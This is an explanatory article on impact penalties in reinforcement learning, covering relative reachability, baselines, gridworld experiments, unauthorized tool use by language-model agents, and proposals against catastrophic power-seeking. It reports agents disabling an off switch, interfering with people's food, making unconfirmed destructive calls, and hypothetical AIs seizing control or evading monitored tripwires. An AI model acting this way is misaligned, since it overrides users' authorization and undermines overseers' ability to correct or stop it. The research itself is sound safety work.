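# What Impact Penalties in Reinforcement Learning Are For, and What They Can Achieve

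## How an impact penalty works

An impact penalty is a term in a reinforcement learning agent's reward function that lowers the reward when the agent changes its surroundings. Designers use it because they can usually say what job the agent should do, but can rarely list everything it should leave alone while doing it.

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called the agent, through the consequences of its own actions. At each time step, the agent observes the current state of its environment (such as where a robot is and whether a door is open) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents this cycle as common to most reinforcement learning algorithms. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview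 of the field, describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The reward therefore has to reflect everything the designer cares about, because two policies with the same expected total are equally good by this measure.

### What a task reward leaves out

The usual example comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase, because the route through it is shorter and the reward doesn't depend on the vase's condition. Amodei and colleagues argue more generally that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats the rest as unimportant, so an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage at its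 task.

Subtracting reward for breaking the vase protects only the vase. The robot might still short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such item in advance. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes this difficulty by splitting the reward into two components. The first covers the task, and designers find it fairly easy to get right because they have been thinking about the task. The second covers how the agent should behave in its environment whatever the task, and it is much easier to get wrong because it has to deal with everything else that could happen.

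A side effect is an effect of the agent's behaviour that its task did not require, and a negative side effect is one that people mind. Irreversibility alone does not determine whether an effect is a side effect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares the vase example with an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Broken eggs are as permanent as a broken vase, but the agent must break eggs to make an omelette, whereas the robot can avoid the vase by taking another route across the room.

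Better training will not remove side effects of this sort. A more competent robot with the same reward finds the route through the vase sooner. Lindner and colleagues restrict the term "side effects" to effects that would remain even if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the reward as written. They leave accidents during learning to separate research on safe exploration.

The argument for penalizing change in general, even though people mind only some changes, assumes that people have usually arranged the places where agents work to suit themselves. An arbitrary disturbance is then more likely to make a place worse than better. For this reason, Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average. Lindner and colleagues call a penalty on large changes a coarse approximation of the missing environmental part of the reward. The assumption is plausible for an office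 or a kitchen, but weaker wherever conditions are already bad or getting worse.

### The formula and a small case

Most proposals share one form:

reward = task reward − λ × deviation from baseline

The penalty weight, λ, is a non-negative number that sets how heavily impact counts relative to the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues write the same expression with a different Greek letter. The agent receives this combined reward at every time step.

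For example, suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching the far side of the room and loses 1 point for each step. The short path takes four steps and goes through the vase, while the path around the vase takes six. The deviation is 1 if the robot breaks the vase and 0 otherwise, and the penalty applies only once.

| Route | Steps | Task reward | Deviation | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
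| Through the vase | 4 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Around the vase | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

At λ = 1 the robot breaks the vase, because that scores 5 points and going around scores 4. At λ = 3 it goes around. The switch comes at λ = 2, because the shortcut saves two points before the penalty. If the way around took nine steps, it would earn only 1 point, and the robot would break the vase even at λ = 3. So a given λ protects the vase only if the detour loses fewer than λ points compared with the unpenalized shortcut.

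The same arithmetic applies to the omelette. If the finished dish is worth 10 points and takes two eggs, each adding a deviation of 1, then at λ = 3 the agent nets 4 points by cooking, so it cooks. At λ = 6 it would net −2, so it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a strict constraint partly because of cases like this. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette however large the reward, while a penalty allows the damage a task requires if the task is valuable enough.

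In this example, however, the deviation of 1 came from someone who already knew about the vase, and a designer with that knowledge could have put the vase in the reward and skipped the penalty. An impact measure is useful only if a general rule that doesn't mention vases assigns a higher number to the room with the broken vase. Designing such a rule means choosing a baseline and a deviation measure.

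### Baselines and deviation measures

A baseline is the state or course of events with which the measure compares the agent's effects. The starting-state baseline is the state of the environment when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had acted as it did until the latest step and then done nothing. A deviation measure turns the difference between the actual situation and the baseline into a number.

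The choice of baseline matters even in the room with the vase. Suppose the robot breaks the vase on the second of its four steps. Compared with the starting state, the room contains a broken vase after the second, third and fourth steps, so the robot receives the penalty λ three times. The inaction baseline gives the same result, since a robot that had never moved would have left the vase whole. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot receives the penalty only once, because standing still after the second step would not mend the vase. The table above counts the penalty once. If it were counted three times, the robot would take the detour once λ exceeded two thirds, rather than 2.

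"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent a null action that has the same effect as switching it off for one time step. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had earlier proposed comparing the world with one in which nobody had ever turned the agent on. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two definitions differ slightly, because a machine can influence its surroundings just by being there.

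The simplest candidate for the deviation measure is a distance between two states, but that distance depends heavily on how the designer describes the states. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is constantly changing if the description includes the position of the blades, but not if it includes only that the fan is on. Later measures compare what remains possible from each state. Relative reachability measures how much harder other states have become to reach, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals.

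### How the idea entered machine learning

Armstrong had discussed low-impact agents informally in 2012, and Amodei and colleagues credit him. Their paper, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, presented the problem to the machine learning community as ready for experiments. It listed five research problems concerning accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. The first was avoiding negative side effects.

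The leading suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is an "impact regularizer". In machine learning, a regularizer is an extra term in the objective that steers training away from unwanted solutions. Here it would penalize change to the environment or limit how much change the agent may cause. The paper considers comparing the present state with the initial one, but notes that the agent would then resist every source of change, including other agents and the natural course of events. Comparing the outcome with that of a passive policy avoids some of this. But passivity is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box can be dangerous. The paper suggests that a policy already known to be safe, even if not very good at the task, might be a better baseline.

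Another suggestion was to learn the regularizer from many tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture, so what one learns about side effects might transfer to the other.

Amodei and colleagues also proposed penalizing influence, meaning the agent's capacity to cause side effects, even if it causes none. A cleaning robot should perhaps not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. They considered measuring influence by empowerment, which is roughly the amount of information that an agent's possible actions can convey to its future surroundings. But they showed that empowerment can be low when the potential impact is large, and high when the impact is small. A button that cuts power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent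 can only press it or not. An agent whose every action is written down by a bystander has maximal empowerment but may have almost no impact. A penalty on empowerment could even lead the agent to destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

Another proposal was to make the agent uncertain about its reward and have it assume at the start that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. This would give the agent a reason to avoid large effects without a separate penalty. A suggested first experiment was a toy environment with a simple goal, such as moving a block, and many vases in the way. The obstacles would change every episode so that the agent could not succeed by memorizing one safe route.

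Amodei and colleagues wrote that avoiding side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, which are harms to other people: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." The aim is to keep the agent from harming other people's interests, and an impact measure serves that aim only to the extent that change and harm are correlated. For example, a robot that waters a drooping plant on its way across the room changes the room without harming anyone.

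### Value-agnostic measures, and what is in dispute

A designer could try to separate harm from mere change by building information about human preferences into the measure. Alex Turner, who later developed AUP with colleagues, addressed this choice in a 2018 list of properties that a good impact measure should have. Under the definition he adopted, a quantity is value-laden if an agent would need a great deal of information about what humans want, and how to apply that information, to work it out reliably. A value-agnostic measure needs no such information. For example, the share of initially reachable states that the agent can still reach is value-agnostic, while the output of a neural network that scores how much "bad change" has occurred is value-laden.

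Turner wanted measures to be value-agnostic because he saw the penalty as protection in case efforts to give an AI system the right values fail. If the penalty relied on those same efforts, both could fail together. He also thought a measure should work with any task and in any computable environment, give the same result however the agent represents the world, and penalize impact in proportion to its size and irreversibility. It should also heavily penalize plans that would become dangerous if someone switched the agent off halfway through. In July 2020 Turner added a note that he no longer endorsed this way of grading impact measures. The distinction between value-agnostic and value-laden measures does not depend on the grading scheme, and it remains the clearest way to classify proposed measures.

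How strict an impact measure must be depends on the harm the designer wants to prevent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) returns to the example of the robot and the vase. It calls an outcome detrimental if people get less value than they would have if nobody had deployed the agent. Breaking a vase is detrimental by this definition, but hardly catastrophic. To express degree, the paper adds a second, typically far lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and considers how far the agent has pushed value down towards it. A designer worried about household damage needs a penalty large enough to send the robot around the vase. A designer worried about the loss of most of what people have built could accept a penalty that lets the vase break, provided it reliably prevents the far larger loss.

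Is an impact penalty meant to prevent side effects of every size, to prevent only catastrophes, or to restrain an agent while its designers are still unsure of its objective? And how much can a value-agnostic penalty achieve towards any of these aims, when the same change can be harmful in one setting and helpful in another?

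## The view that penalties exist to prevent side effects

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, has made the most detailed case for using an impact penalty to prevent side effects of every size. Her argument starts from the premise that no designer can list every possible side effect. Without a general penalty, a designer can write a separate penalty for each possible disruption, choose in advance which features of the environment must stay the same, or correct the reward after the agent goes wrong. Krakovna and colleagues accept that these methods can be enough for agents that work in a narrow set of environments. But the work takes a lot of human effort, and they doubt that designers could keep up as environments become more complex and varied.

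In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compare the difficulty of preventing side effects to the frame problem, a puzzle in AI research that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Anyone who describes what an action changes also needs a way to state everything it leaves unchanged. Correcting the reward after each accident doesn't solve this, because a correction covers only what someone has foreseen or already seen. The researchers expect the problem to get worse, since more capable agents are better at finding gaps in a reward. They argue that without a general method, people will be able to deploy AI systems only in narrow domains where the designer can list everything the agent should not do.

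People could instead teach an agent to be careful through demonstrations or feedback. Krakovna and colleagues are unsure how well an agent would learn general caution this way. That depends on how varied the demonstrations and feedback are and how well the agent generalizes from them, both of which are hard to measure. They expect a built-in penalty to be more reliable, and suggest combining it with human feedback to reduce the amount of feedback people have to give. In 2018, no experiment supported this prediction.

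### Catastrophe as a large side effect

Krakovna applies the same reasoning to the worst outcomes. In a May 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, she discussed the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into paperclips. In her view, the loss of the Earth is a side effect of making paperclips, just as the broken vase is a side effect of crossing the room. She thinks many of the catastrophes people fear from advanced AI are side effects in the same sense.

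She calls the aim "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated, and it may be very hard to specify exactly what people want, but a rough rule such as "have little impact" might still capture much of what they don't want. An agent with a good impact penalty could fail to do what its designers intended, but it would at least not convert everything into paperclips. The position is attractive because one rule would prevent both minor side effects and disasters. A designer would not have to distinguish trivial disturbances from disastrous ones beforehand, which is useful because disasters that have never happened are the hardest to list.

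The definition fits the paperclip example less well than the vase example, where the robot can go around the vase. An agent whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has to destroy the Earth, because the Earth contains material for more paperclips. The destruction is as necessary to that goal as breaking eggs is to making an omelette. It is a side effect only relative to what the designer meant, which was presumably a reasonable supply of paperclips.

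A penalty can work without settling this question of definition. It lowers the agent's reward if the agent converts the Earth, whether or not the task requires it, so the agent does so only if the extra paperclips add more reward than the penalty subtracts. The argument therefore depends on whether the penalty rises steeply enough with the damage.

### Relative reachability, step by step

Krakovna and colleagues measure damage by the options it removes. Their measure, relative reachability, starts from a number for how easily the agent can get from one state, x, to another, y:

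R(x; y) = γ^N

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs on the best route, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor greater than 0 and at most 1. If chance affects the route, R is the expected value of γ^N under the policy that maximizes it. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, a state a hundred steps away about 0.37, and a state the agent can never reach 0. Every state has a reachability of 1 from itself.

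The next step compares the current state, c, with the baseline state, b. For each state s, the measure takes the drop in reachability, R(b; s) − R(c; s), and replaces it with zero if reachability has gone up. The final step averages these drops over all the states in the environment:

deviation = (1 / number of states) × sum over s of max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

Because the formula ignores increases in reachability, an agent can't make up for destroying one option by creating another. The value of γ determines whether reversible damage counts. At γ = 1, the number of steps needed to reach a state doesn't matter, so the formula penalizes the agent only for making states impossible (or, where chance is involved, less likely) to reach. Below 1, it also penalizes the agent for making states take longer to reach. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna gave the example of a vase that the agent could mend.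 After the vase breaks, the agent can still reach states with an intact vase, but doing so takes more steps than if it had walked around the vase.

A box that the agent can push but not pull illustrates the measure. Suppose the box stands in the middle of an empty room of three by three squares, and the baseline is the room with the box still there. Let γ = 1, and let a state be the box's position. To push the box in any direction, the agent must stand on the opposite side. From the middle, the agent can eventually get the box to any of the nine squares.

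If the agent pushes the box against the middle of a wall, it can't get between the box and the wall to push it back out. It can still slide the box along the wall, so three squares remain possible. If the agent pushes the box into a corner, it can't move the box at all, and only one square remains.

| Position of the box | Squares still possible | Relative reachability penalty | Plain reversibility penalty |
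|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the room | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Beside a wall | 3 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | 1 |
| In a corner | 1 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 | 1 |

(The penalties are shown before multiplying by λ. Including the agent's own position in the state would multiply the number of states by eight and leave the fractions unchanged.)

The last column gives the simpler measure that relative reachability replaced. A plain reversibility penalty depends only on whether the agent can restore the baseline state. It can't once the box has left the middle, so both positions receive the maximum penalty. Suppose the corner route scores 2 points more than the wall route before the penalty, which applies once, at the end. With relative reachability, the agent prefers the wall once λ exceeds 9. No value of λ has this effect with the reversibility penalty, because a small λ leaves the shorter corner route ahead and a very large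 one stops the agent from moving the box at all.

Once a task has forced an agent to take one irreversible action, further irreversible actions add no penalty. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, called this the "what the hell effect". For example, if an agent has to break an egg to make an omelette, breaking the egg already incurs the whole reversibility penalty, so the agent receives no extra penalty for then burning down the kitchen.

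Relative reachability does penalize the fire more, but its penalty can grow slowly as damage increases. Suppose a room has many vases, each either intact or broken for good, and a state records the condition of every vase. Breaking one vase makes half of all the combinations unreachable, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and after ten it is about 0.999. The penalty for a hundred broken vases is therefore less than twice the penalty for one. The deviation can never exceed 1, so the penalty in one time step never exceeds λ, whatever the agent destroys. This is a serious difficulty for the idea that the same penalty covers vases and catastrophes, because enough task reward can outweigh even the maximum penalty.

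As one possible remedy, Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states that people value and learning those weights from human feedback. This would put human values into the measure, and Krakovna has since said that a useful measure probably needs to include some of them.

### The box and sushi experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure in 2018 and compared more penalties in a 2019 revision of the same paper. They used gridworlds, which are small environments where the agent moves one square at a time on a grid. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring at random at first and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers then scored its behaviour with a performance function hidden from the agent, where 1 meant the desired behaviour and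 0 the unsafe behaviour, and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

In the box environment, a box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the agent loses 1 point per move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still move it. Both routes leave the agent on the far side of the box, so it can't restore the starting arrangement.

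An agent with no impact penalty pushed the box into the corner. So did every agent penalized for making the baseline state unreachable, whichever baseline the researchers used. Agents with a relative reachability penalty took the longer route and scored close to 1 with every baseline, as did agents with a version of AUP. The researchers had predicted this result from the formulas. The outcome here depended on the deviation measure. Changing the baseline did not help the agents with the unreachability penalty, because that measure still penalized both routes equally.

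The sushi environment tests for a fault that the penalty itself can introduce. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt on the way doesn't change the number of steps it needs. An agent without a penalty had no reason to touch the dish and mostly left it alone, scoring 0.8.

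With the starting-state baseline, the agents with relative reachability and AUP interfered by taking the sushi off the belt, and scored 0. The dish was uneaten at the start, and once the person eats it, every state with an uneaten dish becomes unreachable. The agent is then penalized as much as if it had destroyed the dish itself, so taking the sushi away from the person lowers its penalty. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the meal adds no penalty. Agents with this baseline or its stepwise version left the dish alone.

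Interference by a powerful agent would be much more serious than interference by an agent in a sushi restaurant. In a note she added to the AXRP interview, Krakovna says that a powerful agent might try to gain control of its environment, to keep it stable and stop people from removing options. A penalty meant to prevent catastrophe would then give the agent a reason to cause one. This is why she treats the baseline as an essential part of the measure.

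The sushi test is less informative about the plain reversibility penalty. In her 2018 post, Krakovna reported that an agent with this penalty took the dish. In the 2019 experiments, the corresponding agent did not take it, because the belt never runs backwards and the agent could not return to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and could not influence the choice. Krakovna later described this as an artifact of the gridworld.

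Penalizing only lost options also has a drawback. In another of the 2019 gridworlds, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for decreases in reachability disabled the switch, while agents penalized for changes in either direction did not. But penalizing an agent for creating options as well as removing them gives it less reason to improve anything, so neither version is clearly better.

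These experiments show that the formulas behave as intended when λ is chosen using the hidden performance score. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score. A designer deploying a new agent has no such score. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna suggested starting with λ so high that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent begins to act usefully. She acknowledged that a designer might skip over the safe range if the steps were too large, and that the range might be narrower in complex environments than in the box world.

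The 2019 agents also had a perfect simulator of what would happen if they did nothing, and computed the reachability of every state from every other state. Krakovna and colleagues said the exact measure was not feasible beyond gridworlds. They also found a case where doing nothing is the wrong comparison. If the agent is driving on a winding road, inaction at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would have spilled any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent is not penalized for spilling it.

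### Side effects as obstacles to later tasks

Relative reachability began as a formula that seemed to fit people's intuitions about impact, a starting point Krakovna has called somewhat ad hoc. In a 2020 paper, she and her colleagues look for a reason behind the formula by asking why people mind side effects. They answer that people will later want the agent to do other things in the same environment, and don't yet know what those things will be. On this view, breaking a vase today matters because the agent can't put flowers in it tomorrow, and it would not matter if nobody were ever going to use the environment again.

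To make this precise, Krakovna and colleagues imagine that a second task follows the current one and starts from whatever state the agent has left behind. Each possible second task consists of reaching one particular state, and all are equally likely. The agent receives an extra reward for how well it could do on average:

future-task reward = weight × average over tasks of γ^(steps to that task's goal)

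The agent gets this reward in full when the current task ends, and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each earlier step. Simple goals of this kind partly cover more complicated ones. For example, an agent that has kept two vases intact can still do a later task that needs both. The plain reversibility penalty is a special case in which the only future task is returning to the starting state. It fails with the box because it ignores every other use that people might have for the room.

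On its own, the future-task reward leads to interference. Suppose a person is about to eat a sandwich, and the agent can either let them or take the sandwich away. There are two states, "uneaten" and "eaten", and two possible future tasks, one for reaching each state. With γ = 0.99, if the agent takes the sandwich away, it can do the "uneaten" task at once and the "eaten" task in one step, for an average reward of (1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995. If the person eats the sandwich, the "uneaten" task becomes impossible and the average falls to 0.5, so the agent gets a higher reward by taking the sandwich away.

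Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive with an imaginary reference agent that follows a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, during the current task. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal, so whichever arrives first has to wait. The reference agent let the person eat the sandwich, so it can never complete the "uneaten" task, and the real agent therefore earns nothing for that task. Keeping the sandwich earns (0 + 0.99)/2 = 0.495 and letting the person eat it earns 0.5, so the agent no longer gains by interfering.

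In a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. If the agent needs n steps to reach a goal and the reference agent needs m, the reward is γ to the power of whichever number is larger. The agent therefore loses reward compared with the baseline only when it needs more steps than the reference agent, and the loss equals the drop in reachability that relative reachability penalizes. Krakovna found it reassuring to arrive at a familiar formula from a different starting point.

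The derivation gives a reason to preserve options, so the measure leaves out effects that people mind even though every option stays open. For example, a robot that wakes a household at three in the morning may leave every later task as achievable as before. Krakovna noted in 2018 that people might care about effects that remove no future options.

### The 2020 experiments, and tests since

Krakovna and colleagues ran the new method on the sushi and box environments, on a plain vase environment, and on variants of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck. Collected coins disappear, so the agent can't complete these puzzles without doing something irreversible. The researchers compared an exact calculation of the future-task reward with an estimate from a small neural network. This time they chose the largest weight that still let the agent complete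 its task (or earn at least 90% of the task reward, for the network version), which a designer could do without a hidden score.

The table gives the average number of times per episode that each agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect in the other environments.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes with coins | Three boxes with coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
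| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility agent avoided the vase because it could reach the goal without doing anything irreversible. When it had to collect coins, it got as many boxes stuck as an agent with no extra reward. The exact future-task agent with a baseline made no mistakes, but the calculation ran out of memory with three boxes. The network could handle three boxes and got about one of them stuck per episode. That is much better than getting all three stuck, but it is still a high failure rate for such a small puzzle.

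Testing has been slow to move beyond these environments. In May 2021, Krakovna said the most complex test of any impact measure so far was in SafeLife, a larger and more varied grid environment where other researchers had tried AUP. She said the field still lacked basic results in more realistic settings, such as a simulated room where an agent has to walk around vases. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025), which deals with rewards based on logical descriptions of the desired behaviour, still used the box puzzle to test whether agents avoid side effects.

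### Defining interference

Krakovna and colleagues give a precise definition of the interference shown in the sushi example. If the task reward is removed, so that the agent receives only the impact term, and any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, the impact term creates an incentive to interfere. An agent with no task should do best by following the baseline policy, which usually means doing nothing. The researchers proved that their method with a baseline meets this condition in every deterministic environment.

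The proof does not extend to stochastic environments, where chance affects what happens. Krakovna gave an example on AXRP in which a person has a 10% chance of walking in and eating the sushi. If the person comes in, the agent should let them eat it, and if nobody comes, the agent should not destroy it. But if the penalty compares the outcome with an average over both possibilities, in which the sushi survives 90% of the time, the agent is penalized for most of the loss whenever the person comes in. It therefore again has a reason to keep the sushi away from them.

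The comparison should be with what would have happened on this particular occasion. In a simulation, researchers can do this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the simulator's chance events. The person then comes in during both the agent's run and the baseline, or during neither. Krakovna found this unsatisfying because it is unclear what would replace the seed in the real world. Almost every setting where people would use such an agent is stochastic from the agent's point of view, so the guarantee against interference does not yet cover the cases that matter most.

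Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, raised another problem. The definition specifies which policy should be best when the agent has no task, but does not rank the others. An agent with a task must depart from the baseline, and the definition does not distinguish a route that disturbs the sushi from one that doesn't. Krakovna agreed that this needed work, and said her definition was the best precise version she had found.

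The definition also takes the baseline policy as given, but which baseline to use is still unsettled. The 2020 paper runs the baseline from the beginning of the episode. It rejects the stepwise baseline, which had done well in 2019, because of how that baseline handles delayed effects. Krakovna said in 2021 that none of the available baselines satisfied her. She was more confident that any good impact measure would involve changes in the available options.

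### Side effects of language-model agents

The same problem now appears in language models that act through software tools. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, cite the work on relative reachability as an earlier form of their concern. They built a simulated office with 18 tools for contacts, calendars, email and tasks, and labelled each tool by its effect. A destructive tool makes a change that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, which the recipients will have read.

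Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made 94 destructive calls without the user's confirmation in 498 office tasks. In 10% of the tasks it changed something unrelated to the request. After training on examples of correct behaviour, it solved about 99% of the tasks with no such violations. Kovalenko and Redchych then tested the models in an online shop with tools they had never seen. The untrained model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 tasks, while two versions trained on the office examples made 24 and 37. The trained models had learned to ask before using particular tools, but in the shop they often paid for goods without asking. Adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions and varying the tool names in training only reduced the count from 24 to 19.

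The lesson carried over only partly to a new setting, which fits the doubt that Krakovna and her colleagues had expressed about teaching caution by example. Kovalenko and Redchych did not test an impact penalty, so their result is not evidence that one would have carried over better.

Larger models have the problem too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, on 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. For each task, the researchers specified which changes the user had authorized. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Many of the unauthorized changes came from ambiguous requests, such as forwarding an email when two messages fit the description and the model should have asked which one. Without the ambiguous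 tasks, the figure for successful runs falls to 4.1%. The test records whether the user had authorized a change, not how much harm it did.

On 115 of the tasks, the researchers also tested a policy of asking for confirmation. It reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

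## The view that penalties exist to prevent catastrophe

Other researchers want an impact penalty only to stop a very capable AI system from causing a catastrophe, even if smaller side effects still occur. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of this work, Naiff and Goel (2023) start from an agent that can cause an existential catastrophe and has an incentive to do so. They see the task as guaranteeing that the agent chooses not to.

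### A powerful AI with a careless goal

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) gives three examples of goals that sound harmless: making paperclips, filtering spam from an email account, and curing a particular person's cancer. A weak system would probably pursue them as its designers intended. A very powerful one could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient. Armstrong and Levinstein propose limiting the AI's total effect on the world instead of adding ever more conditions to each goal. An AI with a badly chosen goal would then make a few more paperclips and do nothing else of importance.

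Their formula has the usual form, with a task term u and a penalty R multiplied by a weight. They also require that u have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, while R has none. This deals with a weakness of relative reachability, whose penalty has a maximum that a large enough task reward can outweigh. Suppose u can't exceed 1, and a modest plan already achieves 0.9. Taking over the world could then add at most 0.1, so if R is large enough, the penalty exceeds the gain even when the weight is small.

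Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which the AI was never successfully turned on. To define that world precisely, they imagine that the switch-on signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then compare what it expects to happen if the signal gets through with what it expects if the gas blocks it. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people outside can't tell whether it is running, because they might act differently if they knew it was.

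The harder problem is deciding which differences between the two worlds matter, since any action moves some atoms and the differences grow with time. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for the candidate who wins. They don't count this as high impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election. Their measures therefore compare what the AI could predict in advance.

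One proposal describes the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. An AI that gained great power would presumably disturb some of them. In the example formula, R is the largest change in the probability of any combination of values.

This formula has two weaknesses. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so R has an upper limit after all, and the designer must choose the weight accordingly. R can also stay close to zero when the world is completely transformed. With only 100 independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to go either way, every combination has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. An AI could rule out half of the combinations and double the probability of the rest, and R would still be close to zero. Armstrong and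 Levinstein mention that "softer" versions might work. A version that added up all the differences would detect this change.

Another of their proposals uses a large set of utility functions, each of which scores possible worlds differently. The AI's impact counts as small if knowing that it was turned on makes little difference to the expected score on any of them. A third treats an effect as small if nobody could later detect it, as when someone lived in 19th-century London and left no trace.

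A penalty strict enough to prevent disaster may also prevent useful work. Armstrong and Levinstein consider gradually lowering the penalty's weight, as Krakovna later suggested, but they don't think this is especially safe, because a single reduction might skip the safe range. There might also be no safe range, because even a report that an AI had done something could affect economic policy or the future development of AI.

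"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" proposes a way for low-impact AIs to aim a laser that could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. An ordinary low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. The designers therefore build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Alice is penalized only for the impact her answer would have if Bob were switched off. The laser would then miss for lack of a vertical coordinate, so her answer would change little. Bob's penalty likewise assumes that Alice is off. Both are in fact switched on, and together they deflect the asteroid. The arrangement fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other, because each would then be acting on an assumption that it can observe to be false.

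Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set their billions of variables to any values. The penalty has to discourage the AI before it reaches that point.

### Turner's argument about power

Turner, who developed AUP, objects to guarding against catastrophe by monitoring variables that describe the state of the world. In a series of illustrated essays, he compares these variables to tripwires. Designers hope that any plan with a large effect on people will change at least one of them, but an agent still benefits from finding a plan that changes none. Turner would prefer to remove the agent's incentive to find such a plan.

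Turner starts by defining a catastrophe, for a given person or agent, as an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. He thinks most human catastrophes ruin the prospects of almost everyone, whatever their goals. In his example, a person builds a settlement, and someone else seizes it, fortifies it and hires guards. The newcomer can now keep the land or give it back, while the builder can do very little with it. The newcomer has gained power, which Turner defines as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and the builder has lost it.

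Turner thinks a capable AI system would have the same reason to take control from people. A paperclip maximizer can make more paperclips with more resources and can't make any if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to take control even though it doesn't hate anyone. Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture holds that when the best policy for a badly chosen goal is catastrophic, the cause tends to be the agent's incentive to gain power.

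The conjecture depends on two further claims. The first is that people who keep control of the future can still make it go reasonably well. Human values are complicated, but Turner argues that the ability to satisfy them is less fragile than the values themselves, because people with energy, time and resources can usually build something good even after a setback. The second is that an AI would realistically take this control from people only to serve its own goal. Turner allows for exceptions, such as an agent that values harming people for its own sake or one that mismanages a power grid and starts a nuclear war. He also leaves out dangers that arise when many people deploy similar systems at once.

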